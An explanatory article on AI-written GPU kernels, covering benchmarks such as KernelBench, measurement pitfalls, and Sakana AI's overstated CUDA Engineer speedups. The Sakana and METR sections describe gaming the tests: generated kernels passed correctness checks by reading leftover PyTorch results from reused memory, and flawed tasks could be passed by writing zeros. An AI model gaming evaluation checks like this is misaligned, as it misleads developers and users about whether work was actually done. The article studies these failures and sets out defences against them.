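# AI-generated GPU kernels and automated systems optimization: claimed speedups, verified speedups and training time saved

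## What a GPU kernel is and how a speedup is measured

AI-generated GPU kernels are low-level programs that AI systems write to carry out the arithmetic of neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. They belong to a wider field, automated systems optimization, in which AI systems also tune training code, compilers and the software that assigns jobs to machines in a data center. The appeal is mostly lower cost, since training and running large models occupies many thousands of chips and faster programs save electricity and hardware. Since December 2024, developers have reported speedups from a few percent to several hundredfold. Some of the largest came from faults in the programs that tested the kernels, and even a real speedup on one kernel may shorten a training run by very little.

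In CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, a kernel is a function that runs on the GPU. Launching a kernel starts many threads that execute the same code in parallel, according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*. One layer of a neural network may need a kernel to multiply two matrices, another to add a constant to each result and a third to set negative results to zero. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write neural networks, has ready-made kernels for such operations. By default it launches them one by one, which programmers call eager mode.

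Triton is a language and compiler for writing kernels in a Python-based environment. A Triton program describes operations on a block of data, whereas a CUDA program describes what a single thread does. Pallas is a similar tool for JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, and also targets TPUs, Google's AI chips. cuBLAS is NVIDIA's library of optimized matrix multiplication kernels, which are hard to outperform. FlashAttention is a family of kernels for attention, the step in which a language model calculates how relevant the words in a text are to one another.

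### Why moving data can cost more than arithmetic

A kernel loads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, computes, and writes the results back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that main memory on the A100, NVIDIA's 2020 data center GPU, holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors also has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is roughly ten times as fast but far too small to hold a model.

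A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it loads or stores data. Horace He (2022) calculated in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* that an A100 can load about 400 billion 32-bit numbers per second and perform nearly 20 trillion operations in the same time. Because a kernel must also write its results back to memory, it has to do about a hundred operations on each number before the arithmetic takes longer than the transfers. Horace He tested this with a kernel that repeatedly doubled every number in an array. The running time barely changed until the kernel was doing 64 multiplications per number.

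A kernel's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does per byte moved. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* approximates a kernel's running time as the longer of its memory time (bytes divided by memory bandwidth) and its arithmetic time (operations divided by the peak arithmetic rate), assuming the chip can overlap the two. The V100, an older NVIDIA chip, can do about 139 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory. A kernel that sets negative numbers to zero does 0.25 operations per byte, so it spends nearly all its time on transfers and is memory-bound. A linear layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs does 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 examples together, which makes it compute-bound. The same layer does only 1 operation per byte when it processes one example at a time, which makes it memory-bound.

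Horace He cites a count for the language model BERT in which everything other than matrix multiplication made up 0.2% of the arithmetic. These other operations took far more than 0.2% of the running time because they were waiting for data. Normalization ran at about 1/250 of the arithmetic rate of matrix multiplication, and operations on single numbers ran at about 1/700.

### Tiling, fusion and lower precision

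Most of the skill in writing kernels lies in avoiding reading from and writing to main memory. When two N × N matrices are multiplied, each entry of the result depends on a row of one matrix and a column of the other, or 2N numbers. A kernel that fetched these numbers from main memory again for every entry would read 2N³ numbers. For N = 4096 and two bytes per number, that is 275 GB, which the H100, NVIDIA's successor to the A100, would need 82 ms just to read.

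Tiling avoids most of this. A group of threads computes a whole block of the result, say 128 × 128 entries, and steps through the rows and columns together. At each step it loads 128 numbers from each matrix and uses them for 16,384 multiplications, which cuts the traffic 128-fold, to about 2.1 GB. A cache shared by all the processors can handle much of the remaining traffic. Bigger tiles reuse more data but leave fewer tiles to spread over the chip, so some processors may sit idle. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, cuBLAS uses a built-in rule of thumb to choose among several tile sizes, from 64 × 64 to 256 × 128. Anyone who writes a kernel by hand faces the same choice for each matrix shape and chip.

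Fusion combines several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results never go back to main memory. Horace He's example is taking the cosine of every number in an array twice. Two separate kernels read the array twice and write it twice, while a fused kernel reads and writes it once and takes about half as long. Eager PyTorch cannot fuse operations, because it runs each one before receiving the next. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, analyzes the operations together first and fuses many of them automatically. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes a single kernel that runs the entire forward pass of a small language model. The kernel ran over 1.5 times as fast as existing systems and used 78% of an H100's memory bandwidth. Using the full bandwidth would make it at most 1.28 times as fast as it is now, so any larger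 speedup would require reading less data.

FlashAttention combines tiling and fusion. Standard attention over a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) computes an N × N table of scores, writes it to main memory, reads it back to turn each row into weights that sum to one (an operation called softmax), writes the weights out and reads them in again. The obstacle to doing this block by block is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row. Dao and colleagues got around it by keeping two running values per row, the largest score so far, m, and the sum of exponentials so far, ℓ. When a new block arrives with its own values m′ and ℓ′, the kernel updates them:

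m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) · ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) · ℓ′

It rescales the partial output to match, and the final answer equals the standard one apart from rounding. For training, the kernel recomputes the scores when it needs them again, which adds arithmetic. On an A100, with the attention settings of a medium-sized GPT-2 language model, Dao and colleagues counted 75.2 billion operations, compared with 66.6 billion for standard attention. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 ms to 7.3 ms.

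Such gains depend on the chip. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the best tile size varies with the on-chip memory of each GPU generation, and that the A100 and older chips cannot use the 8-bit speedups of FlashAttention-3.

Lower precision, by contrast, changes the numbers themselves. A 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit one, which halves memory traffic. 16-bit calculations can also use the Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices very quickly. BF16 is a 16-bit format common in training. TF32 is a mode that sends 32-bit matrix multiplications through the Tensor Cores at reduced precision. The peak rates below, in trillions of operations per second, come from NVIDIA's Tensor Core guide for the A100 and its H100 data sheet.

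| Format | Bytes per number | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, without Tensor Cores | 4 | 19.5 | 67 |
| TF32 | 4 | 156 | about 495 |
| BF16 or FP16 | 2 | 312 | about 990 |
| FP8 | 1 | – | about 1,980 |

On an A100, switching a large matrix multiplication from FP32 to TF32 raises the peak throughput eightfold, and switching to BF16 raises it sixteenfold. Neither switch requires a cleverer kernel, and both change the results slightly. Whether the lost precision matters depends on the model, but comparing a 16-bit kernel with a 32-bit baseline mostly measures the effect of the number format.

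### The hardware limit

Peak rates also put a floor under the time any kernel can take, known as the hardware limit or roofline. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the announcement of a revised benchmark for AI-written kernels, works out the floor for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16 on an H100:

- The arithmetic comes to 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion per second it takes 0.138 ms.
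- The memory traffic, if the kernel reads both inputs once and writes the result once, comes to 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 MB (in units of 2²⁰ bytes). At 3.35 TB per second it takes about 0.03 ms.

The longer time is the lower limit. If someone reports less than 0.138 ms for this multiplication, the report is wrong, because the kernel skipped part of the work or dropped to a lower precision, or the timing failed. This assumes the ordinary method of multiplying matrices; Strassen's algorithm, for instance, needs fewer multiplications. Real kernels should take longer than the limit, which assumes that the Tensor Cores never wait and that launching the kernel takes no time. The lab therefore also looks more closely at times right at the limit.

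The peak rate is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet gives 1,979 trillion operations per second for BF16, but that figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles throughput when the matrices contain zeros in a certain pattern. NVIDIA (2022) listed preliminary rates of 1,000 trillion without sparsity and 2,000 trillion with it. Using the data sheet's sparse figure would put the floor at 0.069 ms, so an impossible result of 0.1 ms would seem possible.

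The limit also shows how much faster an existing kernel could be made. If the current kernel takes 0.2 ms, no replacement that does the same work can be more than 1.45 times as fast, so a claim of 5x can be rejected without further investigation. Large, real speedups are possible only where the baseline is far from the limit, which is more often true of unfused chains of small operations than of cuBLAS.

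### What a fair measurement needs

A speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new kernel's, so 2x means half the time and a value below 1x means the new kernel is slower. The same kernel can count as faster or slower depending on the baseline. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports each speedup against the fastest of three baselines. In its measurements of looking up entries in a large table, a common step in recommender systems, eager PyTorch took 0.182 ms and torch.compile took 0.044 ms. A new kernel that took 0.05 ms would score 3.6x against eager PyTorch and 0.88x against torch.compile.

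The CPU launches a kernel without waiting for it to finish, so a carelessly placed timer measures only the launch. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* recommends synchronizing, which makes the CPU wait for the GPU, immediately before starting the timer and again immediately before stopping it. The first few runs are also unrepresentative, since they may include compilation and other one-time work. Agarwal and colleagues ran each kernel five times as a warm-up, then timed 100 runs and discarded the first. They also started each run with a cold cache. Otherwise, a kernel's input may still be in the cache from the previous run, which can make the kernel appear to beat the memory limit. A 4096 × 4096 matrix in BF16 takes up 34 MB, and the H100's cache holds 50 MB. Timing errors can also hide a real speedup. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew one because an earlier timing loop let the GPU idle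 between runs, which lowered its clock speed.

Choosing the matrix sizes takes as much care as timing the kernel. With very small inputs, most of the measured time is the overhead of launching the kernel, so good and bad kernels get similar times. The Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of tasks in its first benchmark that finished within microseconds, and enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 ms. Performance can also change sharply between neighboring sizes. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a multiplication on an A100 splits into exactly 108 tiles, one for each processor. Widening one matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544 creates nine more tiles, which have to wait for a second round, and the running time roughly doubles. A kernel tuned for one convenient size may therefore lose its advantage on the sizes that real models use.

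A kernel must also compute the right result. Rounding can make a correct kernel's output differ slightly from the baseline's, so test programs accept small differences. The usual check compares outputs for a few random inputs of one fixed size. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical mistakes in nine kernels, such as a missing square root or a missing factor of one half, and all nine passed a check of this kind. Sarkar then varied the sizes, deliberately including awkward ones such as 1, 3 and 1,025, and compared the outputs with a 64-bit reference under tighter tolerances. This test caught all nine faulty kernels and wrongly flagged none of 15 correct ones. One faulty softmax failed on 13 of 30 random sizes and on none of ten regular ones. The experiment shows how weak the usual check is, but not how often AI systems make such mistakes, because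 Sarkar planted the bugs.

A loose tolerance alone can make a correctness check worthless. Agarwal and colleagues point to a benchmark task that applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each correct output is around 0.0000025, but the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. They recommend measuring error relative to the size of the correct answer, confirming that the kernel has filled its output, and testing properties that the result must have, such as each softmax row summing to one.

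### From one kernel to the whole job

Even a flawless measurement of one kernel leaves open how much sooner the whole job finishes. That depends on how much of the running time the operation took in the first place. If its share is s and its speedup is k, the fraction of total time saved is

s × (1 − 1/k)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If an operation takes 10% of a training run, doubling its speed saves 5% of the total time, and making it 100 times as fast saves 9.9%. No kernel for that operation can save more than 10%. If several operations run one after another, their savings add up, each calculated with its own s and k. The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Agarwal and colleagues put the saving from a 1.235x speedup on 40% of the running time at 9%, but the formula gives 7.6%.

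The share s must be measured on the job as it runs now, with its best existing kernels in place. FlashAttention's end-to-end speedup, for example, varied widely with the starting point. On the attention step alone, it ran up to 7.6 times as fast as PyTorch's implementation. Dao and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 on texts of 1,024 tokens up to three times as fast as with widely used implementations. On BERT-large, with texts half as long, the gain was 15% over the record from MLPerf, an industry speed competition whose entrants had already tuned their code.

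## KernelBench and the first kernel-writing agents, December 2024 to early 2025

In December 2024, researchers at Stanford University released KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs for language models to speed up. They built it because people take a long time to write good kernels. FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), engineers took two years after the release of the H100's chip generation to adapt the algorithm to it.

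### The tasks

Each KernelBench task gives the model a short PyTorch program and the exact sizes of its inputs. The model has to return a program that computes the same result faster. The model may replace some or all of the operations, fuse them or change the algorithm, and it may write in CUDA, Triton or any other language. The basic prompt contains one example, a kernel that adds two arrays. KernelBench tests only the forward pass, in which a network computes its output from an input, and not the backward pass, which training also needs to determine how to adjust the network's weights.

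The tasks come in three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution (the sliding filter used in image networks). PyTorch usually runs these with heavily tuned kernels, many of them closed-source, so the baseline is hard to beat.
- Level 2 has 100 chains of several operations, for example a convolution followed by adding a constant and setting negative numbers to zero. A model can gain here by fusing the chain, although torch.compile does that too.
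- Level 3 has 50 whole networks, among them AlexNet, an early image classifier, and MiniGPT, a small language model.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's original *KernelBench* announcement also describes 20 "aspirational" tasks built on language models from Hugging Face, which hosts a widely used library of them. To solve these tasks, an AI system would have to read and change the library's source code. The lab published no results for them.

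For Level 2, a script picked one large operation at random and added two to five smaller ones, and a language model turned the list into code. The lab cleaned up and checked every task by hand, but some still made little mathematical sense. One applied softmax to a single number per row, which always gives 1.

### Checking and scoring

The test program ran each kernel on five sets of random inputs, all of the same size, and compared its output with PyTorch's. If PyTorch's value was y, the kernel's value could differ from it by up to

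0.01 + 0.01 × |y|

KernelBench initially accepted any value from 1.97 to 2.03 when the correct answer was 2, and any value from about −0.009 to 0.011, including zero, when it was 0.001. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab deliberately set a loose tolerance so that models could try lower precision or a different algorithm. It fixed the input sizes because it wanted cheap kernels specialized for one size. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the tolerance for 32-bit numbers was later tightened to 0.0001. Sarkar finds that kernel tests typically set tolerances ten to a thousand times larger than the kernels' actual errors.

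Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each to see whether five inputs were enough. Fifty kernels passed every time, and 19 ran but returned wrong values every time. The other 31 did not compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. Testing on more inputs of the same kind would therefore have caught no more errors. But the test gives little evidence of whether the kernels work on inputs of other sizes or with other kinds of numbers.

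For speed, the researchers used an L40S, an NVIDIA data center GPU. They ran each program three times as a warm-up and averaged the next 100 runs. Their score, fast_p, combines correctness and speed:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model attempts five tasks:

| Task | Output | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.4x |
| B | correct | 0.9x |
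| C | correct | 1.1x |
| D | correct | 13x |
| E | wrong | 6x |

Four of the five kernels are correct, so fast_0 is 80%. Two of those four are faster than the PyTorch baseline, so fast_1 is 40%, and one is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 20%. Kernel E is incorrect, so its speed doesn't count. The average speedup of the four correct kernels is 3.85x, even though half of them are slower than PyTorch, because D's speedup is so large. Their geometric mean (here the fourth root of the product), which later studies often use, is 1.5x. Outliers like D don't distort fast_1, but it counts C and D equally.

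### The first scores

In the first published comparison, each model had one attempt per task and received no test results. The table shows fast_1 against eager PyTorch. The last column is the average across levels, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 16.0% |
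| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% | 1.6% |

Each model beat PyTorch on less than a fifth of the tasks. The two leaders, R1 and o1, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fewer than 55% of their kernels failed, compared with more than 70% for the other models, mostly because more of their code compiled and ran. All the models struggled about equally to compute the right values. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little CUDA, which makes up 0.073% of The Stack, a large public collection of code.

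Most of the correct kernels were also slow. The median speedup was below 1x on Levels 1 and 3 and only slightly above it on Level 2. On a standard matrix multiplication, o1's kernel took 3.39 ms, compared with 0.397 ms for PyTorch's. None of the generated kernels successfully used the Tensor Cores, without which a large matrix multiplication is unlikely to match cuBLAS's speed.

The largest speedup was 13x, on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, so the multiplication only rescales each row of the other matrix. The task's PyTorch program built the full diagonal matrix and did a complete matrix multiplication, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kernel just rescaled the rows. The speedup is real, but it comes from a wasteful baseline, and a programmer could get most of it by changing one line of the PyTorch code.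 DeepSeek-V3 similarly got a 2.9x speedup on GELU, a function that many networks apply to each number separately, by fusing the series of small operations that the reference used to compute it.

The scores also depended on the baseline and the GPU. On Level 1, R1 beat eager PyTorch on 12% of tasks but torch.compile on 38%, although torch.compile is supposed to be faster than eager PyTorch. torch.compile adds a small fixed overhead to every run, and many Level 1 tasks were so short that this overhead mattered. R1's Level 2 score rose from 36% on the L40S to 47% when the same kernels ran on an A10G.

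### More attempts, error messages and profiles

Programmers seldom write a fast kernel on the first try. They compile it, fix the errors, time it and look for the slow part. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a model gains from working this way.

The simplest change was to let a model try the same task many times and keep its best kernel. Allowing 100 attempts per task raised DeepSeek-V3's Level 2 score from 4% to 37%. Repetition helped only on tasks the model had some chance of solving. On 34 convolution tasks in Level 1, DeepSeek-V3 produced no correct kernels, even with 100 attempts at each.

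In another experiment the model had ten turns per task and saw its previous kernel each time. In some versions it also saw compiler errors, test results and the kernel's running time, or those together with the output of a profiler, a tool that breaks the running time down by operation. R1's fast_1 scores, counting the best kernel from the ten turns, were:

| What R1 saw | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 250 tasks |
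|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% | 19.6% |
| Its previous kernel | 18% | 44% | 4% | 25.6% |
| Also errors, test results and running time | 41% | 62% | 12% | 43.6% |
| Also the profiler's output | 43% | 72% | 18% | 49.6% |

The number of tasks on which R1 beat PyTorch rose from 49 to 124 without any change to the model. Feedback from errors and test results produced most of the gain, and the profiler helped mainly on Level 2. Weaker models gained much less. Llama 3.1 70B never got above 9% on any level, and the profiler's output lowered DeepSeek-V3's Level 3 score from 22% to 14%, a difference of four tasks.

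On one convolution task, for example, R1's first kernel took 9.1 ms. Four of the next nine did not compile, but the eighth took 1.13 ms, eight times as fast as the first. This best kernel ran at 0.42x the speed of eager PyTorch, which took 0.47 ms, and 1.19x the speed of torch.compile, which took 1.34 ms.

Advice on how to write kernels helped less than feedback. When the researchers added three worked examples to the prompt (a fused GELU, a tiled matrix multiplication and a small version of FlashAttention), o1's Level 2 score fell from 24% to 16%. It attempted harder techniques, and more of its kernels didn't work. Those that did work were often better. For 77% of the Level 1 matrix multiplications, o1's new kernels were faster than its earlier ones, though generally still slower than PyTorch. When the researchers gave the models the GPU's specifications, R1 attempted Tensor Core instructions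 in about half of the Level 1 matrix multiplications, and most of these kernels failed to compile.

### NVIDIA's loop with DeepSeek-R1

NVIDIA engineers built a similar loop around R1 in February 2025. NVIDIA's *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* describes a verifier program that ran on an H100, analyzed each kernel R1 wrote and turned its findings into the next prompt. The engineers focused mainly on variants of attention, for which they ran the loop for 15 minutes. They report that the results in some cases beat kernels written by skilled engineers.

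On KernelBench, the loop produced correct kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks and for 96% of Level 2 tasks. These figures measure only correctness (fast_0), and NVIDIA gives no KernelBench speedups. Correct kernels are often no faster. For example, in the ten-turn experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, R1 wrote a correct kernel for 95% of Level 1 tasks but a faster one for only 43%. NVIDIA's loop showed that a model with a verifier and some extra time could nearly always get a simple kernel right, which no model had managed in one attempt.

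### Why the early scores misled in both directions

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, re-evaluated KernelBench in early 2025 in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*. METR argued that earlier tests had under-elicited the models, meaning that the set-up kept them from showing what they could do. R1's jump from 49 tasks to 124 supports that view. So does METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which compared AI agents with human experts on research engineering tasks, including optimizing a kernel. Most of the agents' solutions across the tasks were no better than the starting code, but on the kernel task o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine human experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat PyTorch on 7% of KernelBench tasks in one attempt. When results vary this much, a single attempt is a poor measure of what a model can contribute,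 because a user can run it many times and keep the best result.

METR also found that some of the tasks were not worth solving. Its quality filters removed 43 of the 250, according to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, for reasons that included the following:

- The correct outputs were so close to zero that the tolerance of 0.01 swallowed them.
- The outputs barely changed from one random input to another, or were the same along a whole dimension.
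- The calculation reduced to a constant. The mean of a softmax over n numbers, for instance, is always 1/n.
- A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, carried that memory over from one test run to the next.

In the first three cases, a program can pass without doing the work. The lab disputed part of the list and kept operations that look odd but occur in real networks. It repaired most of the other tasks and replaced the few it could not fix.

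One of the faulty tasks appears as an example in the original paper. It runs a convolution, normalizes the result so that each group of numbers has a mean of zero, and then takes the mean. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) excluded it and two other Level 2 tasks because PyTorch's own output is zero whatever the input. A kernel that only wrote zeros would therefore pass, and it would run far faster. R1 spent ten turns on the example task, most of them failures, and ended with a kernel that took 1.33 ms, compared with 1.29 ms for PyTorch.

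The short running times probably inflated more scores than the faulty tasks did. On an H100, PyTorch originally finished the task of setting negative numbers to zero in 0.013 ms and a sum in 0.0148 ms. If launching a kernel takes 0.005 ms and a chain has five operations with 0.002 ms of work each, running them separately takes 0.035 ms. Running them as one fused kernel takes 0.015 ms, a 2.3x speedup that comes entirely from skipping four launches. If each operation had 1 ms of work, as in a large model, skipping four launches would yield only a 1.004x speedup. Fusion also saves memory traffic, which matters at large sizes, but the original tasks could not separate the two effects.

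Many of the early wins were on this scale. Ouyang and colleagues list 11 Level 2 tasks on which o1 beat PyTorch after seeing the worked examples, and PyTorch needed less than 0.1 ms on five of them. R1 also had by far its best scores on Level 2, where fusion saves the most launches, so its 72% is probably the most inflated figure of the period. After the Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the tasks, the sum took 5.41 ms. In *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels*, Gimlet Labs reports that its AI-generated kernels ran 1.87 times as fast as the baseline on the original tasks and 1.24 times as fast on the revised ones. Apple's chips differ from NVIDIA's, and the revision changed more than the sizes, so the drop gives only a rough idea of the effect of launch overhead.

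These faults become more serious as elicitation improves. A developer who samples 100 kernels and keeps the fastest one that passes is also selecting for kernels that pass by mistake. A loose check may let through an occasional bad kernel when a weak model makes one attempt, but over thousands of attempts a bad kernel will often be the fastest to pass, because it skips the work. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, ran into this problem in February 2025, and the problem has grown as models have improved. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with stricter checks and a baseline that used the Tensor Cores, its average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x.

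## The Sakana AI CUDA Engineer, February 2025

Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer on February 20, 2025. The system used language models to translate PyTorch programs into CUDA and then search for faster versions, and Sakana claimed speedups of 10x to 100x. Within a day, readers showed that a kernel with an advertised speedup of about 150x did little of the required computation and ran about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana apologized. Its revised paper in September reported an average speedup of 1.49x on KernelBench after excluding faulty tasks.

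### Translation, search and an archive

In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran their system on all 250 KernelBench tasks, using an H100. The system first rewrote each PyTorch program as a function with the network's weights among its inputs. The language models translated these functions into CUDA more reliably than PyTorch modules, which normally store their weights internally.

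A model then wrote a first CUDA version. The system compiled it and compared its output with PyTorch's. If there was an error message, a language model condensed it into feedback for the next attempt. The system repeated this process up to ten times. With this feedback, o1-preview translated 89 of the 100 Level 1 tasks, compared with 63 when it made ten separate attempts without feedback. All the models together translated 229 of the 250 tasks. Most of these first versions were slow. Half of o1-preview's Level 1 translations ran at 0.43x PyTorch's speed or less.

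The system then ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly generates variants and builds on the best. In each round, it drew four new kernels from a pool of four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o). The prompt included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the models could infer what had made the later ones faster. It could also include profiler output and a piece of general advice, such as tuning the block size. Ten rounds produced 40 kernels per task, and the search improved running times by 34% on average.

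The search could also combine kernels, a step called crossover. The system sorted earlier kernels into three groups by code similarity, took the fastest from each group and asked a model to merge their techniques. On one test task, multiplying lower triangular matrices, the search reached a speedup of 4.41x with crossover every second round, 0.65x with crossover every fourth round and 0.49x without crossover. Luck may explain much of that difference, because the three settings gave similar results on the other five test tasks.

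Finally, the system kept an archive of working kernels. For a new task, it looked up the most similar PyTorch programs in the archive and put their kernels into the prompt. This let it translate 6 of 15 tasks that it had previously failed, although three of the six kernels only matched PyTorch's speed and the other three ran at 0.01 to 0.03 times that speed. Sakana published the archive as a data set of 30,615 kernels, 17,481 of which had passed the correctness check.

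Lange and colleagues follow one network, the image classifier ResNet-18, through the whole process. The first translation still called PyTorch's convolutions and ran at 1.04x. The search then produced a kernel that fused an addition with the step that sets negative numbers to zero, which brought the speedup to 1.32x. Rearranging the threads and using on-chip memory raised it to 1.44x. Generating a kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

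### The claims

The system's typical speedup was 1.44x, but Sakana advertised far larger ones. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes Sakana's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over both eager PyTorch and torch.compile. The project page by Lange and colleagues lists speedups of up to 381x for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of each image separately, and up to 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices.

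The results for all the tasks were much more modest:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over eager PyTorch | 1.13x | 1.54x | 1.29x | 1.34x |
| Median speedup over torch.compile | 2.53x | 1.45x | 0.92x | 1.49x |
| Tasks at least as fast as eager PyTorch | 63 | 93 | 30 | 186 |
| Tasks at least as fast as torch.compile | 69 | 61 | 19 | 149 |

Sakana also reported a median speedup of 1.52x, but only for the 186 successful tasks. On whole networks, the median kernel was slower than torch.compile. The high Level 1 figure against torch.compile is not very informative because the compiler adds overhead on short tasks, and Lange and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison.

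A few false results hardly change a median over 250 tasks, but the claim of 10x to 100x speedups depended entirely on a handful of extreme kernels being correct.

### What readers found

An X user called main_horse tested one of the published kernels, which Sakana had listed with a speedup of about 150x. It was probably the lower triangular multiplication kernel, whose advertised speedup of 147x is the closest match. In the test, it ran about three times slower than PyTorch. main_horse also found that the kernel gave the right answer only when PyTorch ran first, which suggested that it was somehow reusing PyTorch's result.

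Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked OpenAI's o3-mini what was wrong with the CUDA code, and it found a subtle error within seconds. With the error fixed, the kernel computed the right answer but ran about three times slower than PyTorch. Beyer also pointed out that Sakana's program had timed the kernel twice and got wildly different results, which should have made the researchers question them. He added that such simple CUDA code had no chance of being faster than cuBLAS.

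### How an idle kernel could pass the test

The exploit depends on how PyTorch manages GPU memory:

1. The test program runs the PyTorch reference on a random input, which leaves the correct answer in GPU memory.
2. When a program no longer needs an array, PyTorch does not erase it. It keeps the block of memory and reuses it for the next array of a suitable size.
3. The generated code creates its output array with torch.empty, a function that reserves memory without clearing it. The array can land on the block that still holds the old answer.
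4. The kernel writes little or nothing to the array.
5. The test program compares the array with the reference answer and finds that they match.

In effect, the check compares PyTorch's answer with a copy of itself. The test program needs one copy of the answer for the comparison, so the kernel must pick up a second copy that PyTorch has already released. Such a copy can arise, for example, when a program multiplies two lower triangular matrices and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. The product is already zero there, so the last step only copies the answer, and PyTorch releases the original.

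The order mattered because a kernel that runs first finds no answer in memory to pick up. Testing on five random inputs offered no protection because the reference ran again on each one and left a new answer behind. The Scaling Intelligence Lab later listed this pattern, a kernel that does nothing combined with memory reuse, among the common ways generated code games KernelBench. Testers can prevent this by running the new kernel before the reference or by first filling free memory with junk values.

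The reported speedup of a kernel that writes nothing is also meaningless. Such a kernel takes only as long as its launch, so the speedup mostly reflects how long PyTorch took to do the computation.

Sakana and its CEO, David Ha, described this as the system cheating, but it required no intent. A language model only had to make an ordinary mistake that left the output unwritten. The search then ranked the faulty kernel first because it was by far the fastest to pass. The models could then be shown that kernel as the best example in the next round. It could also enter the archive in the same way and be included in prompts for other tasks.

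### Warnings that Sakana missed

Six days before Sakana's announcement, METR published results on a revised KernelBench. While inspecting its solutions by hand, METR removed one that was "way too fast". METR believed that torch.empty had reused the reference solution's memory, which already contained the correct answer. Lange and colleagues cite METR's work in their paper and report that, in their own experiments, language models occasionally exploited weak correctness tests.

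METR's results also showed how large a speedup was plausible. Its agent made up to 300 attempts per task, far more than Sakana's 40. Taking the best kernel from any model for each task, METR found a geometric mean speedup of 2.01x, counting failures as 1x. The highest speedup was 30x.

A rough calculation would have ruled out the 147x figure. Multiplying two large lower triangular matrices takes about a sixth as many multiplications as a full product, so a perfect kernel that skipped every zero could be about 6x as fast. Switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to TF32 raises an H100's peak rate by a factor of 7.4. Together, these give a speedup of about 44x. Reaching 147x would require PyTorch's own multiplication to run at less than a third of its peak rate, and large multiplications with cuBLAS usually run much closer to the peak.

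The evaluation harness accepted a wrong kernel, and the researchers then published its speedup without finding out how it was possible. They wrote in their paper that they "sanity-check" their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for trivial or exploitative code. Running the 150x kernel before the reference would have immediately shown that it was wrong.

### The correction

Sakana admitted the fault and credited main_horse with finding it. In a statement added to Hackster's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said it had closed "many of such loopholes" in the harness and would revise the paper, and it "deeply" apologized to readers for its oversight. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha as saying that preliminary results would be "closer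 to the 10% to 100% level", or roughly 1.1x to 2x. The headline describes the original claim as a 100x speedup of training. The February system wrote only forward passes, so even correct kernels would have sped up the use of trained networks but only part of their training.

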